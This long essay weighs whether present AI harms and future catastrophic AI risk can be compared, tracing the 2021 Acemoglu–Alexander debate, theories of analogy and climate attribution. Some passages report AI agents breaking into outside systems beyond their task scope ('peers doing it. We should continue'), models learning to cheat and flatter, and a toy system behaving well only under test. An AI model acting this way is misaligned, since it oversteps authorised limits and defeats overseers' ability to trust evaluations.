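# Are short-term and long-term AI risks comparable? How to judge the analogy, with the climate change and Taiwan cases

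## The 2021 dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by date. *Near-term harm* is damage that AI systems in use now cause, or that critics say they cause, such as the Chinese state's use of AI to monitor the Uyghurs. *Long-term risk* is the chance that more capable AI causes a catastrophe, for example because a system smarter than any person pursues a goal that harms people and nobody can stop it. The term "long-term" is conventional and doesn't imply that the catastrophe is decades away. The risk is usually called *existential risk* if the catastrophe would be human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

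People often compare near-term harm and long-term risk, some to rank them and some to dismiss one of them. One such comparison, from July 2021, started an unusually thorough debate. In a Washington Post article, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who later shared a 2024 Nobel prize, told readers to fear the AI that already existed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the article's logic, and his readers then argued over whether he had read it fairly.

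### Acemoglu's article and Alexander's reply

Acemoglu named Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among those who had warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He agreed that people should be afraid, though "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He wrote that almost all progress so far had been on narrow tasks and had little to do with the general intelligence people imagined. He also did not think existing systems did anything close to true reasoning.

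*Narrow AI* means systems built for one kind of task, such as a formula that scores prisoners for parole. *General AI*, or AGI, means systems that can learn or do most tasks people can. A program that could learn accountancy one month and chemistry the next would be a step toward general AI. Acemoglu (2021) treated narrowness as almost part of the definition of AI. In *Harms of AI*, his slides for a talk that October, he described AI as the current practice of applying machine learning and other statistical techniques to very large data sets to learn "narrow tasks".

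The harms Acemoglu listed were all already happening. MIT News summarised them as effects on the labour market, the criminal justice system and democratic politics. He gave the most space to jobs and called the effect on employment the "most ominous" one. He also pointed to the monitoring technologies that narrow AI gives to corporations and governments. He wanted society and government to oversee AI and steer it away from displacing and watching people and towards extending what they can do. He concluded that the best way to start was to recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

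Acemoglu was more guarded in a working paper with the same title as the talk. He wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he had in mind were imminent or substantial, but he thought they were worth understanding before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence give much the same reason for starting work early.

Alexander had replied by 29 July 2021, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released a reading of his post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he summarized the article as arguing that some people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but AI is dangerous now, so it can't possibly be dangerous in the future. He claimed to find no other argument against future danger in the article.

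Alexander applied the same chain of reasoning to climate change to show what he thought was wrong with it. In his example, someone hears that climate change could cause mass famine and global instability by 2100, and answers that it is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, so the alarmists are wrong and nobody need worry about famine. This is a *parallel argument*, one that has the same form as another argument but a plainly false conclusion, and is offered to show that the form is invalid. He added another from economics, Acemoglu's field, in which a 0.5% fall in the Dow becomes a reason to stop worrying about a future economic collapse.

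In the rest of the post, Alexander said he thought the two camps were natural allies. Research that makes the workings of AI systems visible could show how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions now, and later whether a general AI was hiding its real goal. He then admitted, under a heading that called it hypocritical, that he personally found a lot of the work on present harms unconvincing, including Acemoglu's evidence on jobs. He accepted that surveillance was a real and extremely bad problem, but noted that electricity also helps to run a police state, as it helps nearly everything else, and that any general-purpose technology makes evildoing more efficient. He put superintelligence in another category because it would create "an entirely new class of actor", one whose ethics people only partly control. He guessed that Acemoglu had brought up superintelligence because it made a catchy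 frame for an article about something else.

### Emphasis, Taiwan, and apples and oranges

Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten thought Alexander had taken the article too literally and that Acemoglu wanted a change of emphasis. One took the message to be that people should stop worrying about an eventual Skynet (the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films) to the extent that the worry distracts them from the harm AI is doing today. Another agreed and saw nothing in the essay to suggest that long-term risk was zero. A third asked whether "it can't possibly be dangerous in the future" and "we shouldn't spend time worrying about it now" were the same claim, since only the first seemed worth arguing against.

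One reader who had gone back to the article disagreed. The reader pointed out that Acemoglu could easily have written that we should be afraid "not only" of what AI might become, but hadn't. A world-renowned economist was now on record telling the public to stop worrying, and the reader thought this mattered much more than what he believed in private.

The Taiwan case came up in a reply to the change-of-emphasis reading, on which the advice is to drop a future worry insofar as it distracts from present AI harms. The question in reply was why we shouldn't then also stop worrying about future global warming, or about a Chinese threat to Taiwan, insofar as they distract from those harms. A further question was what justifies setting one future risk against one present risk without arguing that the future risk isn't serious or that these two in particular trade off.

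In economic terms, two concerns are *substitutes* if more support for one lowers support for the other, and *complements* if it raises support for the other. A commenter in the thread then used this distinction to argue that it would make more sense to give up worrying about Taiwan than about superintelligence in order to worry about AI unemployment. They considered worry about Taiwan a "strict substitute" for worry about AI, whereas the long-term and short-term worries about AI were closer to complements.

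One reader quickly objected that Acemoglu had never mentioned climate or China. He was comparing two problems within a single topic, the reader argued, so these "apples and oranges" did not belong in the discussion. The same reader offered a closer analogy. In it, prominent people say that climate change will make the Earth uninhabitable and talk only about colonising Mars. Someone then writes that we should think less about Mars and more about moving people away from the coasts, and unwisely includes the words "stop worrying about Mars colonies". The reader thought it would be odd to treat that as a denial that the climate has a future.

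Another reader replied that the analogy seemed forceful only to someone who already assumed that the Mars people were probably wrong. If you thought it 95% likely that everyone on Earth would be dead within 30 years, this reader argued, a proposal to take *any* effort away from Mars would look crazy. The reader who had offered the analogy partly conceded the point, saying that climate science has fairly good estimates of how bad things are and how they will accelerate, while with AI "we're sort of going in blind".

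Another defence of Acemoglu was that people naturally compare risks that share a cause. Its author gave the example of buying a standing fan that week, and had weighed its price, its usefulness, the chance of an electrical fire and the danger to a hypothetical cat, but not the cost of a Spotify subscription, because the fan didn't cause it. In the same way, someone who starts by thinking about AI will naturally compare the bad things AI might do with each other. A respondent rejected this principle, arguing that people compare a fan with an air conditioner because one can replace the other, and that nobody compares the dangers of fan blades with those of a garbage disposal because both spin.

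One commenter questioned the underlying assumption, writing that you first have to establish why short-term and long-term AI risks belong in "different reference categories", since most people will assume that AI is AI because both carry the name. The standard term is *reference class*, which means the group of cases to which someone assigns an event to judge how likely it is or how to treat it. An insurer who prices a nineteen-year-old's policy from the accident record of young drivers has chosen a reference class. The insurer would quote a different price from the record of drivers with perfect school attendance. Similarly, someone who classes superintelligence with parole software will treat it differently from someone who classes it with threats of war.

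A more conciliatory reader thought the two sides understood worry differently. Acemoglu seemed to treat it as a fixed supply that people have to allocate, and Alexander as something people can produce more of with little extra effort. The reader compared it to a federal budget, where it is easy to find a few more millions for one item, but the total still limits spending on everything else. The reader thought both views were partly right but leaned towards Acemoglu's.

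### The follow-up posts

Alexander took up the budget idea the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He restated the charitable reading as a claim that public interest in AI is limited, so any interest taken up by the long-term risk is unavailable for unemployment or autonomous weapons. He granted that this potentially made sense, but he was puzzled that hardly anyone reasons this way about other subjects.

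His example of complements was police brutality and evidence faked by police. Someone who campaigns against the brutality gains when others talk about the faked evidence, because both topics lower the public's trust in the police. Other pairs seemed neutral to him, such as obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants in poor countries, which compete for newspaper space only as weakly as vineyards and space programmes compete for labour. His closest real example of substitutes was an agency with a fixed sum for disability, where each dollar spent on research into cures is a dollar less for supporting people who are disabled now. He doubted that AI funding worked like this, since the donors who paid for long-term work wanted to reduce existential risks and would not move their money to algorithmic bias.

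Some readers still thought Alexander was using the wrong comparisons. One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten follow-up proposed comparing research on treating post-traumatic stress in people who wake from cryogenic sleep with research on treating it in soldiers. On this view, part of the case against worrying about AI risk is that the problem is fictional or belongs to a world very unlike ours. None of Alexander's police or pandemic examples involves such a problem.

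Alexander returned to the climate parallel in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. A commenter, Eugene Norman, had called it a bad analogy. Norman wrote that nobody disputes that climate change now leads to more climate change later, because "they are the same thing but accelerated". But he thought narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence, since algorithms have no way of becoming self-aware. Alexander answered that self-awareness was irrelevant, as programs without it already beat people at chess and Go. He also denied that narrow and general AI were separate kinds. Although a parole formula will never play chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and he saw it as one point on a scale, with later systems going further along it.

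By then the commenters had offered a variety of comparisons. Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving and calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee to prevent explosions that could destroy whole cities. The engineer is right about the trend but can do nothing useful about it, centuries before anyone discovers uranium. A more sensible colleague tells him to think about Ottoman cannons and the city walls. Alexander responded that the lesson of such stories mostly depends on which cases the teller chooses, since comparing AI to cases where people would have been wrong to worry suggests not worrying, while cases where worry would have helped suggest the opposite.

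### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu still ranks present dangers first, though he no longer tells people to stop worrying about long-term ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu expected AI to add only about 0.55% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over a decade, and that he doubted AGI was close. He wanted the debate to be about displaced workers and inequality. In August, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, quoted him as saying that you would need "your head in the sand" to call current AI a stochastic parrot, a dismissive name for a program that strings together plausible words without understanding. Acemoglu praised the models' advances in mathematics and coding, but he refused to believe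 that everything would work out fine.

When a journalist for elDiarioAR asked Acemoglu directly about existential threat (*Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*), he said that nothing could be ruled out but that this was not the main threat for him. He complained that the debate hides more immediate risks, and listed lost jobs, inequality and the erosion of democracy first. He also argued that democratic institutions are already suffering a "loss of control" to AI, because a handful of companies are building it to automate work and centralise power. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a kind of catastrophe that involves no rogue machine. In the model, AI recommendations become so accurate, and people cut back their own effort so readily in response, that general knowledge eventually vanishes, though everyone still receives good personal advice.

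Acemoglu's fullest recent statement came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside systems. Those break-ins are examples of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning log that the exploit was outside their intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu blamed "distorted intelligence", arguing that developers train models relentlessly on imperfect measures such as user approval and task completion, and the models learn to cheat and flatter. He saw no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. Yet he called preventing rogue superintelligence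 the "more urgent challenge", beside the broader question of whose objectives AI serves, and wrote that "both certainly matter".

The economist Joshua Gans thought this put Acemoglu closer to the people he had once dismissed than he acknowledged. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this combination is "the traditional concern of the AI Safety literature". Gans disagreed with Acemoglu's remedy, which was to confine AI to narrow, well-defined domains. He feared that this would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few.

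## First ask what the comparison is meant to prove

The readers who argued in 2021 about whether the cases were too different to compare disagreed mainly about what the comparisons were for, and little about climate change or Taiwan. A comparison involving near-term harm or long-term risk can serve at least four purposes, and each needs a different kind of similarity.

- **Refuting an inference.** A critic answers an argument with a parallel one, as Alexander did with climate change. The two arguments have to share their logical form, but their subjects can be as different as parole software and hurricanes.
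- **Ranking two concerns.** Someone says that people should worry about one thing rather than another. Both have to draw on the same budget of money, working hours or attention, since otherwise people can give more to one without taking anything from the other.
- **Predicting a future harm.** Someone argues from the damage AI does now to the damage more capable AI will do. The two harms need a shared cause, or some other link close enough for knowledge of one to tell us about the other.
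- **Learning from a present harm.** Someone treats a biased parole algorithm as practice for controlling stronger systems. The methods have to carry over, even if the harms themselves have little in common.

A comparison can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest, so we can't judge the complaint that two cases are too different until we know what the comparison is for.

### What makes an analogy good

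Philosophers have mostly studied *predictive analogies*, in which someone infers that two things alike in known respects will be alike in a further one. A logic textbook from Pima Open uses the example of Alice, who got an A in all four of her philosophy courses so far and has signed up for another. Most people would expect a fifth A, but they would be less confident if they learned that the new course was in mathematical logic and the others were all in ethics.

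The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out arguments by analogy in a two-column table devised by the philosopher Mary Hesse. One example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might support life. The first column lists facts about the familiar case, or *source*. Here that is Earth, which orbits the sun, turns on its axis and supports life. The second column lists facts about the case in question, or *target*, such as Mars, which also orbits the sun and turns on its axis. The last row of that column holds Reid's conclusion that Mars might support life too. Hesse called the similarities between the columns *horizontal relations*. She called the connections within a column, such as any link between a planet's orbit and its supporting life, *vertical relations*.

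In 1966, Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy. The two cases must share features that people can observe. In the source, those features must be causally linked to the feature the arguer wants to project onto the target. And no one can have shown that the target lacks something essential to that causal link. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat isn't conserved. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

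The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds all three requirements too strict. Mathematicians often reason by analogy where there is nothing to observe. Lightning matched laboratory electricity in twelve respects, so Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract it too, though he knew of no causal link between those respects and the attraction to points. And whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, but someone who knows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter can sensibly guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

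Paul Bartha's *articulation model*, from 2010, starts with the vertical relations and has two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature being projected. This connection might be a cause or a mathematical proof. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticizes Bartha's criteria for being only a qualitative list, and they do leave a lot to judgment.

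They are still good enough to catch the common mistake of judging an analogy by counting resemblances. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does. But ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold makes life harder, so the extra resemblance counts against the conclusion.

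The standard also depends on how much the comparison is meant to prove. Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but this was enough for him to test the hypothesis against the facts. Similarly, a comparison meant to get people to look into superintelligence needs much less support than one meant to show that a catastrophe is likely.

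By contrast, a critic can refute an argument by giving another with the same form, true premises and a false conclusion, which shows that the form is invalid. Trudy Govier, a Canadian philosopher who studies argument, calls this *refutation by logical analogy*. The subjects of the two arguments don't need to share a cause or resemble each other. The two main mistakes are using a false premise in the parallel argument and leaving out a premise the original relied on.

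### Testing the famine parallel

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander set out Acemoglu's argument in numbered steps. Without the sarcasm, it goes:

1. Some people say that AI might be dangerous in the future.
2. AI is dangerous now.
3. Therefore, AI can't be dangerous in the future.

His climate parallel, in the same format, is:

1. Some people say that climate change could cause mass famine and global instability by 2100.
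2. Climate change is contributing to hurricanes and wildfires now.
3. Therefore, nobody needs to worry about future famine and instability.

The conclusions don't quite match, since "can't be dangerous" is a stronger claim than "nobody needs to worry". The weaker claim is closer to what Acemoglu wrote, but it doesn't follow from the premises either. One Astral Codex Ten commenter also disputed the second climate premise, quoting research that found no long-term trend in the number of hurricanes. Alexander could replace hurricanes with heatwaves without weakening his argument.

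If this is Acemoglu's argument, the parallel refutes it, because present harm isn't evidence of future safety, for AI or for anything else. Objecting that AI and the climate are too different to compare doesn't help. Alexander can grant that they have nothing in common, since he only needs the two arguments to be alike.

The reply does have some force if Acemoglu relied on a premise with no true counterpart for climate, and arguably he did. He had written that almost all progress in AI so far had little to do with general AI. One commenter counted this as an argument against the future danger, though not a very deep one, since it took up "maybe two sentences". With this premise added, the argument becomes:

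1. Some people say that a future general AI might be dangerous.
2. AI is dangerous now.
3. Progress in AI so far has little to do with general AI.
4. Therefore, people should stop worrying about superintelligence.

To match this version of the argument, the climate parallel would need the premise that the warming so far has little to do with the warming that would cause famine in 2100. That premise is false, so the parallel no longer refutes it. Eugene Norman's objection that the climate harms are one process is therefore good against this version of the argument but irrelevant to the shorter one.

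However, the second premise in the longer version adds no support for the conclusion. The argument rests entirely on the third premise, which Acemoglu asserted without much defence. Even if that premise was true in 2021, researchers might have found some other route to general AI. So I think Alexander's complaint is partly right.

He was wrong that the article contained no argument against future danger, but right that its list of present harms did not support one. Acemoglu has also given up part of the premise. He told Fortune (2026) that the leading models have made genuine advances in comprehension.

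Other writers state the missing premise openly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that misuse of ordinary AI could cause massive death, and that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible. But it goes through the possible paths to extinction and argues that this outcome is unlikely. To rebut that argument, a critic would have to show that some of those paths are more likely than the essay claims, which a climate parallel can't do.

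The same technique also works against people who worry about superintelligence. One Astral Codex Ten commenter argued that research on controlling general AI has to come first, because by the time anyone sees the consequences of failure it will be too late. Another answered, "I am an interdimensional space wizard", and demanded $100 not to blow up the Earth, claiming to be unable to demonstrate this power without destroying a continent. The reply shows that being unable to wait for proof isn't enough to justify acting. It doesn't refute someone who also has independent reasons to think the danger is real, such as that well-funded companies are trying to build these systems.

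### What Acemoglu was arguing

The article gives some support to readers who thought Acemoglu only wanted a change of emphasis. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, Acemoglu (2021) began by complaining that alarm about AI "tends to focus too much on some distant point in the future", which is a complaint about degree. The notorious last sentence also reads differently in context. Just before it, he warned that if AI's loudest enthusiasts make the decisions, they will get the benefits and everyone else the harms. He then wrote that the best way "to reverse this trend" was to recognise present harms and stop worrying about superintelligence. So he recommended dropping the worry as a means to better oversight, and he never wrote that superintelligence would be harmless. The MIT News summary covers the call for oversight and doesn't mention superintelligence.

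On the other hand, Acemoglu was dismissive of the long-term risk. In a 2023 interview with a Richmond Fed magazine, which the blogger himaginary quoted in *Acemoglu EF interview* (2023), he said that arguments about long-term threats "really confuse the debate" and that he wasn't worried about general AI taking over humanity. He partly blamed Hollywood and science fiction for the idea's popularity.

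Acemoglu probably held two separate views, that present AI needed oversight and that general AI was not a serious worry, and used them to rank present AI as the greater concern. He did not infer the second view from the first. Alexander's three-step version is therefore a caricature, though Acemoglu's last sentence makes it easy to read him that way.

His later statements fit this reading. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) still thought the debate focused "far too much" on catastrophe from general AI, but he now gave a reason why this focus might make present harms worse. He argued that the more people talked about how a superintelligent AI might act, the more the public would think it was imminent. Investors would then pour money in, and technology executives would "get another free pass". The 2021 article did not link the two concerns in this way.

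In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Business Today reported in *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025). According to the organisers' announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Someone who thought superintelligence couldn't be dangerous would have had little reason to sign, although people sign such statements for different reasons and the announcement lists economic displacement before extinction.

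### Climate change and Taiwan as rival worries

If Acemoglu was ranking concerns, the famine parallel is much weaker, because a parallel argument only refutes the original if its own conclusion is plainly false. A reader of the Astral Codex Ten follow-up thought the closest climate version of Acemoglu's argument was that people should worry about the impacts already affecting them instead of the long-term risks. This might be wrong, but the mayor of a town that floods every spring could reasonably say it.

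The question about Taiwan is a better test of the ranking. The Astral Codex Ten commenter who raised it also mentioned global warming, so climate change appears in the dispute in two roles. Alexander had set present climate damage against future climate damage, to test whether the first could be evidence against the second. The commenter set future global warming and Taiwan against the present harms of AI, to ask why superintelligence should be the worry that people give up. The argument under attack goes:

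1. AI is doing harm now.
2. Worrying about superintelligence takes attention away from that harm.
3. Therefore, people should stop worrying about superintelligence, at least to that extent.

If you replace "superintelligence" with "a Chinese attack on Taiwan", the premises seem about as true as before. Time spent reading about the Taiwan Strait is also time not spent on parole algorithms. But hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, so the argument needs a further reason to single out superintelligence. This comparison only requires that both are future dangers people could spend time on. It doesn't need Taiwan to be a guide to forecasting AI.

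Two obvious candidates for the missing reason are that superintelligence is a less serious danger than war or global warming, and that it competes with present AI harms more directly than those do. The apples-and-oranges reader's remark that Acemoglu was comparing two problems within one topic could be a reason of the second kind. A columnist with 800 words on AI has to choose between parole algorithms and superintelligence, and wouldn't have mentioned Taiwan anyway. But then the remark is a claim about how people divide their attention, and it needs evidence. Another commenter thought Taiwan was the closer substitute.

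Good arguments for ranking usually state these reasons. When Alexander said that hardly anyone outside AI reasons this way, readers of Astral Codex Ten gave him examples. Some people urge donors to help the sick in sub-Saharan Africa rather than in America, where the same money saves fewer lives. Others urge Democratic donors to fund close races instead of a hopeless challenge to Mitch McConnell. In both cases, a dollar can go to either cause, and a rough common measure exists for what it buys.

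Another reader defended Acemoglu by imagining someone who says not to worry about an overcooked casserole because the kitchen is on fire. The casserole may still be overcooked, but the fire takes priority. The example works because the cook can't deal with both and the fire is obviously worse. With AI, the more urgent harm isn't obviously the bigger one, since the future catastrophe would be far larger if it happened. To rank them, you'd also need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. A third reader replaced superintelligence with the fear that fusion research will accidentally turn the planet into a fireball. That ranking is easy only because almost nobody believes in the danger.

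### Predicting the future and learning from the present

Differences between two subjects matter most when someone uses one to make predictions about the other. Scientists understand the climate much better than they understand future AI. This would be a strong objection if Alexander had argued that warnings about AI will come true because warnings about the climate did, but he didn't argue that.

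Some of his readers did make predictions from present AI, though. One Astral Codex Ten commenter thought Acemoglu's list of harms decisively supported the opposite conclusion. If "dumb AI" is already dangerous, the commenter wrote, then superintelligent AI "must necessarily be even more dangerous". Someone else pointed out that this assumes AI doesn't automatically become better behaved as it becomes more intelligent. In Bartha's terms, the first commenter had to explain what connects an AI system's abilities to the harm it does now, and why that connection should still hold when the abilities are much greater.

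The harm that worried Acemoglu most shows how such a prediction can go wrong. In the 2021 article, he argued that AI hurt workers partly because it wasn't very good. It could replace people in specific tasks, but it didn't raise productivity enough to create demand for labour elsewhere. He conceded that the optimists would have a point if the technology were "truly spectacular". If he was right, someone who extrapolated from this harm to a very powerful AI could wrongly expect it to grow. Surveillance is different, since a more capable system would presumably make it more effective.

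Learning from present harms requires less similarity, because the harms can differ in size and kind as long as the same methods work on both. One of Alexander's examples in the later Astral Codex Ten post was an AI that learned to recognise when it was in a test environment, behaved well there, and went back to its bad behaviour once people tried to use it for real. This happened in a toy system and hurt nobody, and Alexander preferred to study the problem there rather than in an AI that controlled weapons. The toy system's misbehaviour looks nothing like a catastrophe, but studying it is still useful unless a stronger system could defeat the methods that worked on the toy one.

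A commenter called Lizard Man thought that fixing today's problems would certainly teach people something about the long-term threat, if there was one, but that work on the long-term threat wouldn't necessarily help with today's problems. Alexander couldn't "disagree with this too much", but he didn't think it justified working only on the near term.

Acemoglu has also drawn a lesson from climate change. In a Boston Review forum on his proposals for redirecting automation, one contributor used "Acemoglu's own analogy with climate change" to criticize them. Climate policy now includes both mitigation, meaning lower emissions, and adaptation to the warming that happens anyway. The contributor objected that Acemoglu had proposed only the equivalent of mitigation, with no plan for what to do if efforts to redirect AI fail. This criticism is useful even though automation is nothing like carbon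 dioxide. Anyone who rejects all comparisons between AI and the climate has to reject Acemoglu's as well.

### Whether a shared cause justifies the comparison

The Astral Codex Ten commenter with the standing fan gave the best defence of comparing the two AI risks with each other and leaving out Taiwan. The commenter had weighed the fan's risks together, from the blades to an electrical fire, because they all came from the same purchase. Many people who worry about superintelligence think it will come from technology similar to today's AI, so the commenter argued that it was natural for Acemoglu to start with AI and compare the bad things it might cause. To the commenter, demanding that he first assess every other problem sounded like a way to derail the discussion.

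That last point is fair, and answering the question about Taiwan requires only a reason to give up one particular worry, not such a survey.

The answer, again, was that people compare a fan with air conditioning because one can replace the other, and don't compare it with a garbage disposal just because both spin. The buyer also didn't need to compare the fan with a restaurant dinner, since people have a general idea of what $30 is worth to them.

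The garbage disposal example is slightly unfair. The two machines share a feature, spinning, whereas the first commenter was talking about risks with the same cause. The blades and the electrical fire are both risks of buying the fan, so it makes sense to consider them together.

But the buyer considered the two risks together to *add them up* and decide whether the fan was worth having. The risk from the blades was no reason to ignore the risk of fire. In the same way, a shared cause is a good reason to consider both near-term harm and long-term risk when deciding whether to build an AI system, or how to regulate it, but it's no reason to drop one of them. To justify that, you'd need a limit on what you can do about them, like a manufacturer who can afford a better blade guard or a better fuse but not both.

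A shared cause can be a reason to worry about both risks. In July 2026, after signing a statement by economists about AI, Acemoglu described the current focus on general AI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). If he is right, pursuing general AI leads both to lost jobs and to whatever danger superintelligence poses. Redirecting that pursuit would then reduce both, and someone who wants to redirect it would lose a useful argument by telling people to ignore one of them.

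The shared-cause defence also conflicts with the premise that protected Acemoglu's argument against the famine parallel, which is that progress in narrow AI has little to do with general AI. The defence is that the two risks belong together because they come from more or less the same technology. A defender of the 2021 article can't rely on both, and which one they should drop depends on whether general AI will grow out of the systems people use now.

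## Check whether the future danger grows out of present systems

In his comment on Astral Codex Ten, Eugene Norman called present and future climate harm "the same thing but accelerated". He wrote that there was "no certainty" that narrow AI would lead to superintelligence, then added, "In fact it won't." The lack of certainty is easy to accept, and Alexander hadn't claimed otherwise. But the claim that it won't happen is a forecast that needs support. So does Acemoglu's premise that progress so far had little to do with general AI.

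To judge the objection, it helps to know how continuous climate change really is.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a degree of warming

To a good approximation, the warming that carbon dioxide causes depends on the total amount people have emitted since industrialisation. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, describes the relationship as near-linear. It is the short version of the 2021 physical science report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. "Likely" in IPCC reports means a probability of at least two in three.

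You can use this figure to work out what a single year does. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, gives projected emissions for 2026 of 43.3 billion tonnes, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use. The warming from that year's emissions is then:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C

The likely range is about 0.012°C to 0.027°C. Nobody would notice such a change, but 23 years at the same rate would add about 0.45°C.

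The same calculation works fairly well for the past. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that gives 1.08°C of warming. Allan and colleagues estimate that people had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases, which added to the warming, and fine particles from pollution, which offset some of it.

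So Norman was right that this is one process, though "accelerated" is slightly inaccurate. Each tonne emitted causes roughly as much warming as the one before, and CSIRO reports that growth in total emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% in the latest one. Someone forecasting the temperature in 2100 can start from the measured relationship between emissions and warming, and the biggest unknown is how much people will emit.

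### What warming has done already

The evidence linking warming to a particular harm is often weaker. Allan and colleagues call it virtually certain that heatwaves have become more frequent and intense across most land regions since the 1950s, and they have high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main reason. For heavy rain, they call human influence "likely" the main driver. They have only medium confidence that human influence has contributed to drought, and only in some regions.

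Attributing a single event is harder still. Researchers estimate how likely the event was in today's climate, then compare this with its likelihood in a simulated world where people had never emitted greenhouse gases. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) summarises a review of this work by an American expert committee. The committee had most confidence in the results for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain, and least in those for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global climate models to simulate.

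Hurricanes, one of Alexander's examples of present harm, are the disputed case. An Astral Codex Ten commenter quoted research against him that found no rise in the number of hurricanes and no evidence that modern ones are more powerful than past ones. The US Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) similarly states that US historical data do not support claims of more frequent or intense hurricanes.

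The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel replied that the department had looked for a trend nobody had firmly predicted. In *Critique of Chapter 6 “Extreme Weather” in the DOE review*, Emanuel (2025) also showed that hurricanes could have become considerably more common without a detectable trend in the count. He generated 10,000 artificial records of hurricanes reaching the US coast between 1920 and 2024, with the true average of about 2.2 a year, random variation, and a built-in increase of 20% over the period. Only about 12% of the records showed a statistically significant rise. With an increase of 50%, only 40% did.

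Emanuel thought the better test was whether observations matched what physics had predicted. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so a given hurricane should produce more rain. Theory also predicts that a larger share of hurricanes will become very strong, and that they will strengthen faster. He argued that observations now support all three predictions.

Tom Knutson, a scientist at the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, is more cautious. Giving his own views in *Global Warming and Hurricanes*, he wrote in 2024 that it was "premature to conclude with high confidence" that greenhouse gases had pushed Atlantic hurricane activity outside its natural range. He noted that the share of strong storms in one global data set rose mostly because the total number of storms fell. The number of strong storms rose only slightly, and the increase was not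 statistically significant.

Press accounts of the 2026 review also differ. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports that scientists still have low confidence when they attribute specific hurricanes to climate change, whereas Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* lists tropical storm intensity among the high-confidence areas. The two accounts may be compatible if the first is about particular storms and the second is about storm strength in general.

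Alexander's example therefore holds if the claim is that warming makes hurricanes wetter, but probably not if the claim is that warming has made them more numerous. Even with climate change, the model case of a continuous danger, scientists can be sure of the cause and still disagree about one of its best-known effects.

### Trends and tipping points

Knutson also describes how extending a past trend can mislead. The destructive power of Atlantic hurricanes has closely followed the temperature of the tropical Atlantic. If that relationship continued, projected warming would increase this power by roughly 300% by 2100. But destructive power has also followed the *difference* between the temperature of the tropical Atlantic and that of the tropics as a whole. Models project similar warming for both, so this relationship implies only a modest change. Both relationships fit the past well but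 imply very different futures. To choose between them, researchers had to use longer records and models of how hurricanes form.

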